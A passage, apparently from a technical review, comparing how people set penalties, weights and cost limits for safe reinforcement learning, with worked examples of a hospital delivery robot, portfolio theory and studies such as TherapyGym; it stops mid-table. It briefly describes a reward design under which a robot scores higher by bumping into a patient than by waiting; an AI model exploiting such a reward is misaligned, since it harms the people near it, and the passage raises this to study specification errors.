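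Thresholds that people state for one risk at a time can also mislead when a treatment carries several. If the participant would accept at most a 5% risk of infection alone or a 2% risk of cancer alone, a treatment with both would carry twice the risk she would accept for its benefit. She might accept 2.5% and 1% together. *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* (Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez, 2022) describes how to calculate which combinations of risks people would accept for a given benefit. The method is unrelated to the SMART weighting technique.

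Health researchers have mainly compared two ways of obtaining weights, discrete choice experiments and swing weighting, rather than weights with thresholds. In a discrete choice experiment, patients choose repeatedly between treatments, and researchers use a statistical model to infer how much each attribute matters. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* reports results from 307 lung cancer patients who were given both tasks. More than 65% found each task easy, but the two methods produced significantly different rankings of the attributes. *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* makes the same comparison using diabetic patients' preferences for glucose monitors.

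Whichello and colleagues include both the threshold technique and swing weighting in a list of nine promising methods. But *Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies*, the plan for a study of haemophilia patients, notes a lack of guidance on when to use which. Its criteria for a method included whether it could measure trade-offs, whether it had built-in validity checks, and whether patients could complete it unsupervised. *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* compares a wide range of methods by how acceptable and demanding people find them. This comparison doesn't show whether a method gets people what they want.

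### Investors and the chance of falling short

Finance has a more explicit argument for thresholds. In standard portfolio theory, an investor wants a high average return and a low variance, and a number γ, the risk-aversion coefficient, says how she trades one for the other. The investor maximises

E[r] − (γ/2)·Var[r]

where r is the portfolio's return. This has the same form as the penalised objective in reinforcement learning, with variance in place of safety cost and γ/2 in place of the penalty coefficient.

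In *Portfolio Optimization with Mental Accounts*, Das, Markowitz and colleagues (2010) propose asking the investor for a goal instead. She names a threshold return H and the largest chance α of falling below it that she will accept. The computer then maximises the average return subject to that limit. She does this separately for each "mental account", such as retirement, her children's education or money to leave to heirs, because she may accept more risk in some accounts than in others.

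If returns follow a normal distribution, each workable pair of answers implies a value of γ. Let m(γ) and s(γ) be the average return and standard deviation of the best portfolio for a given γ. The implied coefficient is the one that satisfies

m(γ) + Φ⁻¹(α)·s(γ) = H

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In Das and colleagues' example with a bond and two stocks, the retirement portfolio has an average return of 10.23% and a standard deviation of 12.30%. For α = 5%, Φ⁻¹(α) is −1.645, and 10.23 − 1.645 × 12.30 is −10. An investor who accepts a 5% chance of losing more than 10% therefore has an implied γ of about 3.8. The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

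| Accepted chance of losing more than 10% | Implied γ | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 3.8 | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 12.7% | 17.7% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 21.1% | 36.9% |

Different goals can lead to the same portfolio. The retirement portfolio has a 20% chance of losing money, so an investor who set 20% as her limit on that chance would get this one too. An adviser can therefore check an investor's limits by describing the portfolio both ways. If she accepts one description but rejects the other, at least one of her stated limits does not reflect what she wants.

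The table also shows why asking for a threshold is not automatically safer than asking for a weight. An investor who says 10% when she means 5% gets a portfolio with a 44% higher standard deviation. She may also ask for something impossible, a problem that Das and colleagues discuss. Every mix of their three assets has at least about a 12% chance of losing money over the year, so none can meet a 5% limit on that chance.

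Das and colleagues explicitly assume that investors can state thresholds and probabilities better than risk-aversion coefficients, but they did not test this on investors. Their simulations estimate how much a portfolio loses when the coefficient is wrong. This loss is large compared with the small loss from optimising each account separately when investors cannot sell short. But the simulations do not show whether people would make smaller mistakes with thresholds and probabilities.

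They do cite a 1997 study by Robert Barsky and colleagues, which found that risk tolerance measured with questions about specific behaviour matched what people actually did. That supports asking concrete questions, but concrete questions don't have to ask for thresholds. Financial planners already avoid asking for γ directly and infer it from questionnaires. So the practical choice is between two sets of understandable questions, and the obscurity of γ isn't enough to decide between them. Later work has extended the mathematics. For example, *Goal-based portfolio selection with mental accounting* (Bayraktar and Han, 2025) models an investor who keeps a portfolio for each goal and incurs a penalty for moving money between portfolios.

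### What a fair comparison would need

A fair experiment would change only whether people state weights or thresholds. *User acceptance of multi-criterea decision support systems* (2006) used this kind of design to compare two weighting techniques, rating attributes one by one and comparing them in pairs, with the same software and task for both. A similar experiment could compare weights with thresholds for the delivery robot.

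Half the participants would state how many deliveries a collision is worth, and the other half would state the most collisions they would accept in a week, so both halves would answer in familiar units. Within each half, some would give their number once, before seeing any policies, and the rest could revise it after seeing the resulting policy. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of limits from the effect of feedback, which the trial of AIM could not do.

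Participants would then see the full list of policies and choose one, so the researchers could measure how far the policy that each number led to was from the one the person wanted. Ten of the 47 MBA students chose inefficient computers from a printed list, so the software should remove inefficient policies before participants see the list. A second round a month later, with some participants moved to a hospital with wider corridors, would test whether their answers were consistent. Neither Galpin and colleagues nor Lotfi and colleagues tested whether people gave the same answers later, or whether an outsider could check compliance with those answers.

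The hardest part would be deciding what the participants should want. Telling them that a collision costs the hospital as much as five missed deliveries would give the first group its answer, and telling them that the insurer allows three collisions a week would give the second group its answer. Participants who bring their own goals avoid this problem, but some will have an exchange rate in mind and others a duty. The researchers would have to find out which without suggesting either.

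## What have reinforcement learning studies found about setting penalties and cost limits?

Reinforcement learning researchers usually compare penalties with limits in computer experiments. They decide what behaviour they require, search for a penalty that produces it, and count the training runs needed, which can be very many. These counts show how hard it is to turn a requirement into a penalty, not how well a person can say what a harm is worth.

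### Searching for a penalty

Roy and colleagues did the best-known count as part of a project at the video game company Ubisoft. They wanted a computer-controlled character to reach a goal in a small arena. On the way, it had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. With penalties, the reward at each step was

R′ = R − w₁·(not looking) − w₂·(in lava) − w₃·(out of energy)

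R rewards progress towards the goal, and each term in brackets is 1 when the character breaks the requirement it represents and 0 otherwise.

Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. For every combination, they trained a new character for 3 million steps. With only the marker requirement, this took 7 runs. All seven characters looked at the marker often enough, and several also did well at reaching the goal. Adding the lava requirement took 49 runs, and only two characters met both requirements and performed well. One had penalties of 0.1 and 2, and the other 0.25 and 1. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs succeeded.

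The number of requirements is only part of the reason. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking, so almost any penalty worked. But lava lies in the character's way, so the character walks through it if the penalty is too low and stops trying to reach the goal if the penalty is too high.

Suitable penalties may still exist despite the 343 failures, because neighbouring values on the grid differed by a factor of about two and training results vary by chance. Grid search is also inefficient. An engineer who saw the character spending too long in lava would raise the lava penalty and leave the others unchanged. Roy and colleagues accept that expertise and better search strategies can reduce the work.

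Ramirez and colleagues give an example of a search that needs far fewer than 343 runs. They trained a neural network to classify data using at most half of its connections. One penalty produced a network that kept 25% of them, and another produced one that kept 85%. The search then repeatedly tried a penalty between the best two so far, and came close enough to 50% after five more runs. A method that adjusts the penalty during training needed only one run, which is a useful saving when each run takes a week.

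Sometimes a short list of penalties is enough. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a therapy chatbot on conversations with simulated patients. A second language model scored nine therapeutic skills from 0 to 1 and checked for four kinds of safety violation, such as failing to respond to a crisis. The reward was the sum of the skill scores minus a penalty for each violation.

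The study tested penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Before training, the judge found a violation rate of 38%, and the average skill score was 0.16. Training without a penalty raised the skill score to 0.53 but also raised the violation rate to 43%. With a penalty of 0.1, the violation rate fell to 13%, and the skill score reached 0.59. The two larger penalties often made training unstable. Human experts found a smaller drop in the violation rate than the judge did, from 38% to 20%.

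The penalty of 0.1 worked well, but it is an odd measure of how serious a violation is. The judge rates each skill from 0 to 6 and the program divides the rating by 6, so one point on one skill is worth 0.167. The chatbot therefore loses less reward for ignoring a patient in crisis than for dropping one point on how well it sets homework. Presumably no clinician would rank the two that way. The penalty only had to be large enough to affect training and small enough not to disrupt it, and Huang and colleagues found such a value in four tries without anyone having to say how bad a violation is.

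### Letting the algorithm adjust the penalty

Lagrangian methods avoid a separate search by adjusting the multiplier λ during training. The algorithm regularly compares the current cost J_c with the limit d and updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d))

λ rises when the cost is above the limit, which gives safety more weight, and falls when the cost is below the limit, though never below zero. The step size η controls how far λ moves each time.

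The delivery robot has a limit of 3 collisions a week, and in this example it runs whichever policy scores best at the current λ each week. It starts at λ = 0 with policy A, which has 10 collisions. With η = 1, λ rises by 10 − 3 = 7. At λ = 7 the best policy is C, with 1 collision, so λ falls to 5. The robot then runs B, with 4 collisions, for two weeks while λ rises back to 7, where C scores best again. From then on the robot repeats B, B, C. This cycle averages exactly 3 collisions and 83.3 deliveries a week, the most deliveries any mixture of the policies can average within the limit.

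The designer never had to choose λ, but the step size makes a difference:

| Step size η | First weeks | Repeating pattern | Average collisions | Average deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A for 3 weeks, then B for 46 | C, B, B | 3.0 | 83.3 |
| 1 | A for 1 week | C, B, B | 3.0 | 83.3 |
| 10 | none | A, C, C, C, C | 2.8 | 76.0 |

With the smallest step, the robot exceeds its limit for 49 weeks before λ is high enough. With the largest step, it goes back to 10 collisions every fifth week. In every row, an engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets 1, 4 or 10 collisions, never 3.

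Real systems need the same tuning. Roy and colleagues used a step size of 0.03 in the arena and 0.00005 in a much larger open world. They also had to choose how often to update the multipliers and how much experience to use for each update. Frequent updates based on old experience made the multipliers overshoot.

A limit that the system can't meet is also a problem, because the limit's multiplier keeps growing. When Roy and colleagues barred a character from ever touching the ground, the growing multiplier eventually made learning fail. They fixed this by making the multipliers and the weight on the main reward add up to 1.

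That left very little weight for the main reward when there were many requirements. With five at once, the character met them all but never learned to reach its goal. Roy and colleagues then added another limit requiring the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and let this limit's multiplier increase the weight on the main reward. After 10 million steps of training, the character met all five requirements and reached its goal.

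Even with five repetitions, that is 50 million steps, compared with more than a billion for the 343 runs that failed with three requirements. The constrained method did use much less training, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to penalties because each character in the grid had less than a third as much training, and because Roy and colleagues improved the constrained method after it failed but made no similar changes to the penalty method.

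Ramirez and colleagues compared how sensitive fixed penalties and the Lagrangian method are to their settings. In one task, a program had to sort items into two classes and put 70% of them in one class. Fixed penalties gave satisfactory results only within a narrow range of penalty sizes, while the Lagrangian method did so over a much wider range of step sizes. The Lagrangian method took about 5% longer per run on this task, and less than 2% longer when the limit was on the number of connections in a network.

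They conclude that a poor penalty can lead to solving the wrong problem, whereas a poor step size only affects how well the right one is solved. This distinction is fair if training goes on long enough. But if the engineer stops training the robot in the first row of the table after 40 weeks, it will be running B and breaking its limit, just as it would with a fixed penalty that was too low.

### When no penalty gives the right answer

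Ramirez and colleagues also describe a problem that no penalty can solve. The aim is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x, which represents the harm, at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where the harm is 0.5 and cos x is 0.866.

The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x. If c is below 1, the best choice is x = π/2, where the harm is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the best choice is x = 0, where there is no harm but cos x is as large as it can be. At c = 1 these two choices tie, so no value of c leads to π/6.

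Even the correct multiplier, which is c = 0.577 for a limit of 0.5, fails. With it, the right answer, π/6, has a penalised score of 1.155, the highest and therefore worst score between 0 and π/2. The basic Lagrangian method wouldn't settle there either. Ramirez and colleagues used the augmented Lagrangian, a variant that also penalises the square of the violation, and it found the right answer for all eight limits they tried.

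The example has the same kind of dent in its trade-off curve that kept any weight from selecting policy D. A system that can randomise can avoid this problem by choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half. This gives an average harm of 0.5 and an average cos x of 0.5, which is much better than 0.866. The example therefore applies most directly to a single neural network that has to behave the same way every time, and less to reinforcement learning, where policies may randomise.

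Ramirez and colleagues argue for limits only when a requirement is non-negotiable, so their case assumes that someone has already decided that there is a requirement and at what level to set it. They say a penalty may be better for a soft preference, or for a quantity with no clear threshold, because a hard limit can set a sharper cutoff than the problem justifies. They also accept that moderately tuned penalties often work well enough, and that a system that meets its limit in training may break it on new data.

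### Limits on how often something happens

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary cost limits are hard to set by intuition. They propose a cost that is 1 at every step when an event happens and 0 otherwise, so a person can state the limit as a rate, such as being in lava at most 1% of the time.

A computer can convert this rate into the limit that the algorithm needs. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies each later step's reward or cost by a further discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so that distant outcomes count less. If an event has probability p at every step, its expected discounted total is

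J_c = p·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = p·Z

In a long episode Z is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A rate of 1% therefore corresponds to a limit of 0.01 × 100 = 1. With other settings, the same 1% becomes a different number:

| Discount factor | Length of episode | Z | Limit equivalent to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Long | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 63 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | Long | 100 | 1 |
| 0.999 | Long | 1,000 | 10 |
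| 1 (no discounting) | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 10 |

Few people could choose sensibly between 0.1 and 10 here, because the right number depends on technical settings unrelated to lava. Asking them for a rate instead avoids this problem.

The conversion assumes the event is equally likely at every step of the episode. With γ = 0.99, a character that avoids lava for 459 steps and then stands in it forever also has a discounted total just under 1. Roy and colleagues prevent this by giving every step equal weight when they check the limit.

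Rates suit continuous behaviour, such as looking at a marker, better than rare accidents. Suppose the hospital's robot chooses an action ten times a second and works 40 hours a week. It takes 1.44 million steps a week, so a limit of 1% would allow collisions in 14,400 of them. If each collision lasts one step, 3 collisions a week is a rate of about 0.0002%. A manager would do better to state the weekly number and have software convert it to a rate.

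The algorithm would also work poorly with such a small rate. In the arena, Roy and colleagues estimated each rate from samples of 2,000 steps. A robot that has 3 collisions a week would show none in more than 99% of those samples, so its multiplier would nearly always fall. A single collision in a sample would make the estimated rate 240 times the limit.

A limit on events also requires a program that can recognise them. Huang and colleagues checked their chatbot judge against human experts on 388 judgments. The experts found 71 violations, while the judge flagged 129, 68 of which the experts did not consider violations. A 10% limit on what the judge flags would therefore be considerably stricter than a 10% limit on what experts consider unsafe. A penalty has the same weakness because it also depends on the judge.

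Someone using the event-rate method still has to choose the rate. Roy and colleagues allowed 1% of the time in lava in the arena but 0.1% in the open world, and they lowered the required success rate from 99% to 80%. These choices may have been sensible for the two environments, but the method doesn't include a way to make them.

### What happens when the limit changes

Ramirez and colleagues argue that limits carry over from one task to another more naturally than penalties do, because a limit is in the units of the outcome. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) provides a test of this on six simulated robot tasks. In three, a robot has to move fast without breaking a speed limit. In the others, it has to reach a target, push a box or press buttons without hitting obstacles. Each violation adds 1 to the cost.

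Li and colleagues first set a separate cost limit for each task, then used a limit of 20 for all of them. The table shows the returns (total rewards) of a Lagrangian method that was given the true costs.

| Task | Separate limit | Return | Return with a limit of 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (speed) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | +7% |
| Walker2d (speed) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | +1% |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | +6% |
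| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 | – |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | −62% |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | −71% |

Returns on Push and Button fell by well over half, though Li and colleagues overstate the drop when they say returns fell "to near zero". In the speed tasks, by contrast, allowing four times as many violations barely raised returns. The shadow price of the limit clearly varied a great deal, since avoiding one violation reduced the return by about 4% on Push and by less than half a percent on Humanoid.

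Whether the uniform limit was a mistake depends on its purpose. Li and colleagues gave harder tasks looser limits because they wanted tasks that would reveal differences between algorithms, which is reasonable for a benchmark. But if 20 collisions is the most that people near the robot should have to put up with, a harder task doesn't justify allowing 40. The Lagrangian method met the limit of 20 on both Push and Button, with average costs of 19.8 and 18.5, though the robots became less useful, as a strict limit sometimes requires.

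Choosing a limit also doesn't guarantee that the system will meet it. In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano and limited how much power the hands used above a reference level. They tested two algorithms, CPO and CUP, with four hands playing the same piece and limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144.

With CPO, the two stricter limits led to worse playing than the two looser ones, as expected. With CUP, the hands played wrong notes or missed notes most often under the loosest limit. In theory, loosening a limit can't make the best policy worse, because every policy that met the old limit also meets the new one. But an algorithm doesn't always find the best policy, and Xu and colleagues trained only three times with each limit. When the limit was 4.32, both algorithms finished with average costs above it. If someone had chosen that limit because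 higher costs would damage the motors, the trained policies would still have damaged them.

The limits in such studies seldom come from anyone's view of acceptable harm. Xu and colleagues calculated theirs from the length of the piece. Their limit for power was 2% of the number of steps, or 14.4 for a 720-step piece. They kept the same limit when they compared two, three and four hands, so four hands shared the same total allowance as two.

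*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster set of eight safety tasks and uses a cost limit of 25 for all of them. In some tasks, the cost is the number of steps in which a robot moves too fast or leaves its permitted area. In another, it increases with the robot's height above a threshold. A cost of 25 means something different in each case, so the limit can't represent a single standard of safety.

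### What people do when they set the numbers

Tomilin and colleagues write that constraints are often an easier way to express the behaviour a designer wants, citing Roy and colleagues. Roy and colleagues say that researchers generally recognise the potential of constraints to make tasks easier to define, citing the paper that introduced Safety Gym. That paper argued from the form of the problem. Roy and colleagues added evidence about training runs, but did not test whether the penalties or limits people state match what they want.

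Researchers often conflate two claims about penalties. The first is that a computer may need many training runs to find a penalty that meets a given requirement. The grids and the search for a smaller network support this well, at least when there are several requirements. The second is that people are bad at saying how much a harm matters. The grids can't support this claim because the researchers started with limits and used penalties only to meet them, so the penalty for a step in lava wasn't anyone's estimate of how bad that step was.

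The reverse search would be just as awkward. Suppose a manager is sure that a collision is as bad as five missed deliveries, but the software accepts only limits. She would have to try one limit after another until the multiplier settled at 5, whereas she would need only one run if the software accepted a penalty.

Studies of people who design rewards provide some evidence for the second claim. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Serena Booth and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing reward functions. The experts tended to tailor their rewards to their learning algorithm, so a reward that worked with one algorithm could fail with another. Roy and colleagues likewise say that designers end up asking which reward will get a particular algorithm to produce a satisfactory policy.

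Booth and colleagues also found that experts tended to judge how good or bad each action was on its own, even though the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Safety penalties set this way can easily go wrong. A designer might deduct 20 points when the delivery robot bumps into a patient and 1 point for each second it blocks the corridor, which looks cautious. But a robot that waits 30 seconds for a slow patient to pass loses 30 points, so it scores higher by bumping into him. The designer may judge correctly how bad a collision is and still write a reward that encourages one.

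The way people design rewards also matters. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ellis Ratner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan had people design rewards for several environments, including some for a robot arm. They compared the usual approach, finding one reward that works in every environment, with designing a separate reward for each and having a computer infer what those rewards have in common. People found designing separate rewards faster and easier, and it led to better results. Some of the difficulty of stating weights therefore comes from having to think about every environment at once. Setting one limit for every environment might be hard for the same reason, but both studies asked people for rewards, so neither shows whether limits would have been easier.

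Li and colleagues learn a cost and a limit without asking for either number. Their method uses two kinds of judgment: which of two episodes is safer, and whether each episode is safe. A standard way of learning from these judgments was too lenient. On the Goal task, robots trained with it met the learned limit, but their average true cost was 27, above the true limit of 20.

The standard method can rank episodes correctly and still underestimate how bad the worst ones are. For example, if nine episodes have 10 collisions each and the tenth has 150, only one in ten is unsafe, but the average is 24 collisions. Li and colleagues changed the method to assign higher costs to unsafe episodes, which reduced the true cost to 18.5.

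In these robot tasks, a program that knew the true costs gave the answers, 20,000 per task. A person taking ten seconds per answer would need about 56 hours. People also make mistakes, so Li and colleagues tested the method with some of the comparisons wrong. On the Goal task, the learned costs stayed closer to the true costs than the standard method's when 10% of the comparisons were wrong, but were slightly further away when 30% were wrong.

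## What does the evidence predict for people who specify safety?

Researchers have measured how people make trade-offs between cars, apartments and jobs, but not how closely the penalties and cost limits people set for a learning system match what they want. The six predictions in this section apply findings from those consumer and job choices to safe reinforcement learning, and any of them could be wrong. Engineers may catch mistakes that a shopper would not, because they are more used to numbers than most of the students and shoppers in the experiments and can retrain a system that behaves badly.

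### Weights and penalties

Designers who weight reward and cost by importance probably won't notice that the exchange rate between them changes when their software rescales either one. Training programs often divide rewards and costs by their standard deviations to keep the numbers manageable. Suppose a robot's weekly deliveries have a standard deviation of 12 and its collisions have one of 3. With equal weights on the rescaled numbers, a collision counts as much as 12/3 = 4 deliveries. As the robot learns to avoid people, the standard deviation of collisions falls to 0.6, and the same weights make a collision count as much as 12/0.6 = 20 deliveries.

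The arithmetic is certain, but we don't know whether designers would correct for it. In Fischer's experiments, people who gave importance weights made only about an eighth of the required adjustment, so the prediction that designers will adjust too little is the best supported of the predictions about people. Researchers could test it by giving engineers the same robot with two different cost scales and asking for weights before any training. The prediction fails if the engineers change the ratio of their weights in proportion to the scale.

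A penalty per collision avoids the problem only if the program applies it before rescaling. If the program subtracts 5 deliveries per collision and then divides the total by 12, a collision still counts as much as 5 deliveries. If it first divides deliveries by 12 and collisions by 3, and then applies the penalty of 5, a collision counts as much as 5 × 12/3 = 20 deliveries.

Even a penalty that keeps its meaning can have very different effects from one task to another. *HASARD* (2025) introduces a set of safety tasks for agents that act on what they see, and reports results for several penalties. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 cut the cost by 99% and the reward by 68% in a task called Precipice Plunge, but cut both by about 40% in Collateral Damage.

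The second prediction is that the penalties people set will depend on how the analyst asks the question. People tend to give extra weight to the attribute in which they state their answer, stay close to the starting number, and favour safety more when they choose between options than when they fill in a number. Several kinds of experiment support this, though none had people set a penalty for a learning system.

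The closest evidence from reinforcement learning concerns comparisons between behaviours. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts trained robots by judging which behaviour was better. When they could explore and compare groups of behaviours, the resulting policies earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 when they compared pairs. But the experts also gave more judgments when comparing groups, so the form of the question may explain only part of the difference.

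A good test would be to ask each designer how many deliveries six collisions are worth and how many collisions thirty deliveries are worth, then repeat both questions a week later to measure ordinary inconsistency. If the trade-off implied by a designer's answers differs no more between the two questions than between the two weeks, the wording has no effect and the prediction is wrong.

### Limits on one kind of harm

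People will probably state limits on countable events more consistently than limits on an abstract total cost. Suppose the robot's cost goes up by 1 for each collision and by 0.1 for each second it spends within half a metre of a patient. A total of 25 could mean 25 collisions, or 250 seconds close to patients with no collisions. A manager setting a limit on this total must first guess the mix of collisions and time spent close to patients, and if she guesses differently next month, she may set a different limit.

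The support for this is indirect. Baron found that people rely more on the range when a number has no clear meaning of its own. *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives* (Montibeller, 2018), a tutorial for analysts, recommends measures that directly capture what people care about and warns that people give too much weight to proxies. Roy and colleagues argue that users can see which limits are possible for an event rate, since it must lie between 0 and 1, but they did not test how consistently people choose a limit.

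Researchers could ask people for event limits and cost limits on two occasions and compare the policies that result. The prediction fails if the policies change as much between occasions under event limits as under cost limits. Even if the prediction holds, the limits may be poor ones.

The evidence also predicts that people will set limits too close to a benchmark's default or to what the current system does. Tomilin and colleagues let researchers adjust the limit in their benchmark to make a task harder or easier. The default of 25 is therefore not a judgment about acceptable harm, but an engineer who copies the settings file will start from it.

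Researchers also move limits towards what a system can achieve. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that a limit of 0 kept failures very low but hurt performance, so the researchers used 0.1. This need not be anchoring, because they had learned how the stricter limit affected performance.

To separate anchoring from learning, an experimenter could show everyone the same table of policies, then tell half of them that the last robot had 12 collisions a week and the other half that it had 2. A person weighing deliveries against collisions has no use for this information. If her best limit is 4 but she adjusts only halfway towards it from the number she was told, she will say 8 if told 12 and 3 if told 2. The anchoring prediction fails if the two groups' average limits are about the same. The evidence for anchoring in general is strong, but nobody has measured how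 much it affects safety limits.

### Several limits and several environments

When people set limits one at a time, the limits will often be impossible to meet together, or some of them will make no difference. Suppose four people each set a limit that 40% of the available policies meet. If the limits are unrelated, only 2.6% of policies meet all four, and there is a 60% chance that none of 20 policies does. That chance is higher when the aims conflict. The adjustable robot from earlier sections makes 50 + 20√c deliveries a week with c collisions, so making 95 deliveries involves at least 5.1 collisions. No setting will satisfy both a pharmacist who insists on 95 deliveries and a safety officer who allows 3 collisions.

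A limit can also be slack, meaning the system would stay within it anyway. If a robot has 3 collisions and 9 hard stops a week, a weekly limit of 15 hard stops changes nothing, and the limit's shadow price is zero. People may set a slack limit deliberately, since it would still protect patients if the robot later started braking hard more often.

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians handle such conflicts when they plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A clinician may want the radiation to cover more than 95% of the tumour while the bladder receives a dose below 601 centigrays. If plans with that much coverage keep approaching or exceeding the bladder limit, she can lower her coverage target. She discovers the conflict by looking at plans, which someone who fixes every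 limit before training cannot do.

The arithmetic makes this prediction plausible, but nobody has counted how often it happens. To test it, researchers could have people set three or more limits separately for a system whose attainable outcomes are already known. The prediction fails if nearly every set of limits is attainable and every limit in it affects the result. The researchers need to know the outcomes in advance because failing to meet a limit in training doesn't prove that it can't be met. Xu and colleagues stopped training after 5 million steps with average costs still above their strictest limit, and longer training might have met it.

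The last prediction, that the same limit will imply very different trade-offs between return and safety in different environments, follows largely from the mathematics. When Li and colleagues tightened the limit on their button-pressing task, the robot lost nearly 4% of its original return for each unit of cost it avoided. By contrast, *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) reports that tightening a cost limit from 0.1 to 0.001 barely changed the average reward. A designer who relied on the merging result would badly underestimate the return lost in the button-pressing task.

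The prediction would be wrong if shadow prices at a common limit stayed within a factor of two across a broad sample of environments. It is harder to predict whether people who see the shadow prices will loosen the limit in environments where they are high.

### Letting people see the options first

Most of these problems arise because people state a number before they know its consequences. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011) notes that people may find it hard to define their preferences without seeing feasible solutions. Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with this by training a set of policies with different trade-offs and letting someone choose among them.

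*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) argues for this approach over the usual practice of adjusting a reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. It calls that practice "semi-blind" because the designer sees only a few of the possible trade-offs and may stop long before the best one. In one example, a clutch had to engage quickly and smoothly. Engineers first got acceptable results with a single reward, but a later study tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies.

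A single reward also hides the reasons for a decision. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase, and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. The software can only report that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. If it kept the objectives separate, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner could then say whether the robot's risk estimate was wrong or it gave too much weight to avoiding a harmless bump.

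Hayes and colleagues recommend first collecting whatever is known about the user's preferences and deciding whether the system may choose at random. These answers determine which policies the user might want, and therefore which algorithm to use. The last step is to help her pick a policy. Analysts should also find out whether she cares about averages or about each occasion. A commuter with a relaxed employer can make up for a late day with an early one, but arriving early doesn't help a commuter who is fined for every late arrival. The hospital likewise has to decide whether its limit of three collisions a week applies to the average or to every week.

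Engineers have begun to build such sets of policies for practical problems. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) describes policies for trucks on a simulated highway that balance safety, driver cost and energy cost differently. An operator could choose one of these policies without stating a weight.

Choosing gets harder as the number of objectives grows. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, write that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of efficient solutions, and that no standard procedure exists for exploring them. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) describes one way to narrow the search. The user sees one efficient route and names the objective she wants to improve. Without asking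 her for a threshold, the program then picks one that guarantees an improvement and looks for an efficient route that beats it.

Average scores can also hide differences that matter. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a submarine that collects treasure. Two policies may score almost the same for treasure and time although one goes left and the other right. A navy would care a great deal about this difference if the left side belonged to another country. The paper's software flags pairs of policies whose behaviour differs much more than their scores do, and people then decide whether the difference matters. Similarly, two hospital robots could each have 4 collisions a week, one with staff all over the building and the other with frail patients outside a single ward.

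Letting people choose between complete policies doesn't remove every bias. They may still favour the safest one because that choice is easy to justify. An inspector will also need a stated limit after the hospital has chosen.

### A procedure for setting a limit

The evidence suggests asking for a limit early, treating it as provisional, and checking it against an exchange rate before relying on it. The hospital could do this as follows.

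The manager and the engineers first define an event that people can count. They might choose "the robot touches a person", as recorded by its bumper or reported by staff, and agree to average the count over ten weeks. They should also decide now whether a brush against a sleeve counts.

The analyst then asks the manager for a limit without mentioning the previous robot or any default. She says 3 a week. He also asks what the number is based on, since she may have promised it to patients or taken it from the insurer. In this case, she chose it because it sounded like a sensible balance.

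The engineers train the robot in simulation with a limit of 3 and a few higher and lower limits. They show her how many deliveries and collisions each policy produced, along with recordings of typical collisions. The recordings may lead her to redefine the event being limited. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic system whose designers tracked pollution across part of a city, then noticed on a map that it was high around a school. The designers would need a separate objective for such places, just as the hospital might need a separate limit for the ward with frail patients.

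The engineers also report the shadow price, which they may first have to convert to deliveries per collision. If the software divided deliveries by 12 and collisions by 3, a multiplier of 1.25 means 1.25 × 12/3 = 5 deliveries per collision. In the method by Roy and colleagues, where the multipliers and the weight on the main reward add up to 1, the engineers must also divide the multiplier by that weight. Comparing the finished policies is more reliable because multipliers fluctuate during training. In that comparison, going from 3 collisions to 4 adds 5.4 deliveries.

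Next, the analyst checks the shadow price by asking trade-off questions in both directions. Montibeller also recommends trade-off questions to reduce bias in weights. The manager would give up 25 deliveries to avoid 6 collisions, which is about 4.2 deliveries per collision, and she thinks 5 collisions are as bad as losing 30 deliveries, which is 6 per collision. Her answers are inconsistent, but they give a range to compare with the shadow price.

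| Limit | Deliveries | Shadow price | Compared with her range of 4.2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 10.0 | Above it, so the limit looks too strict |
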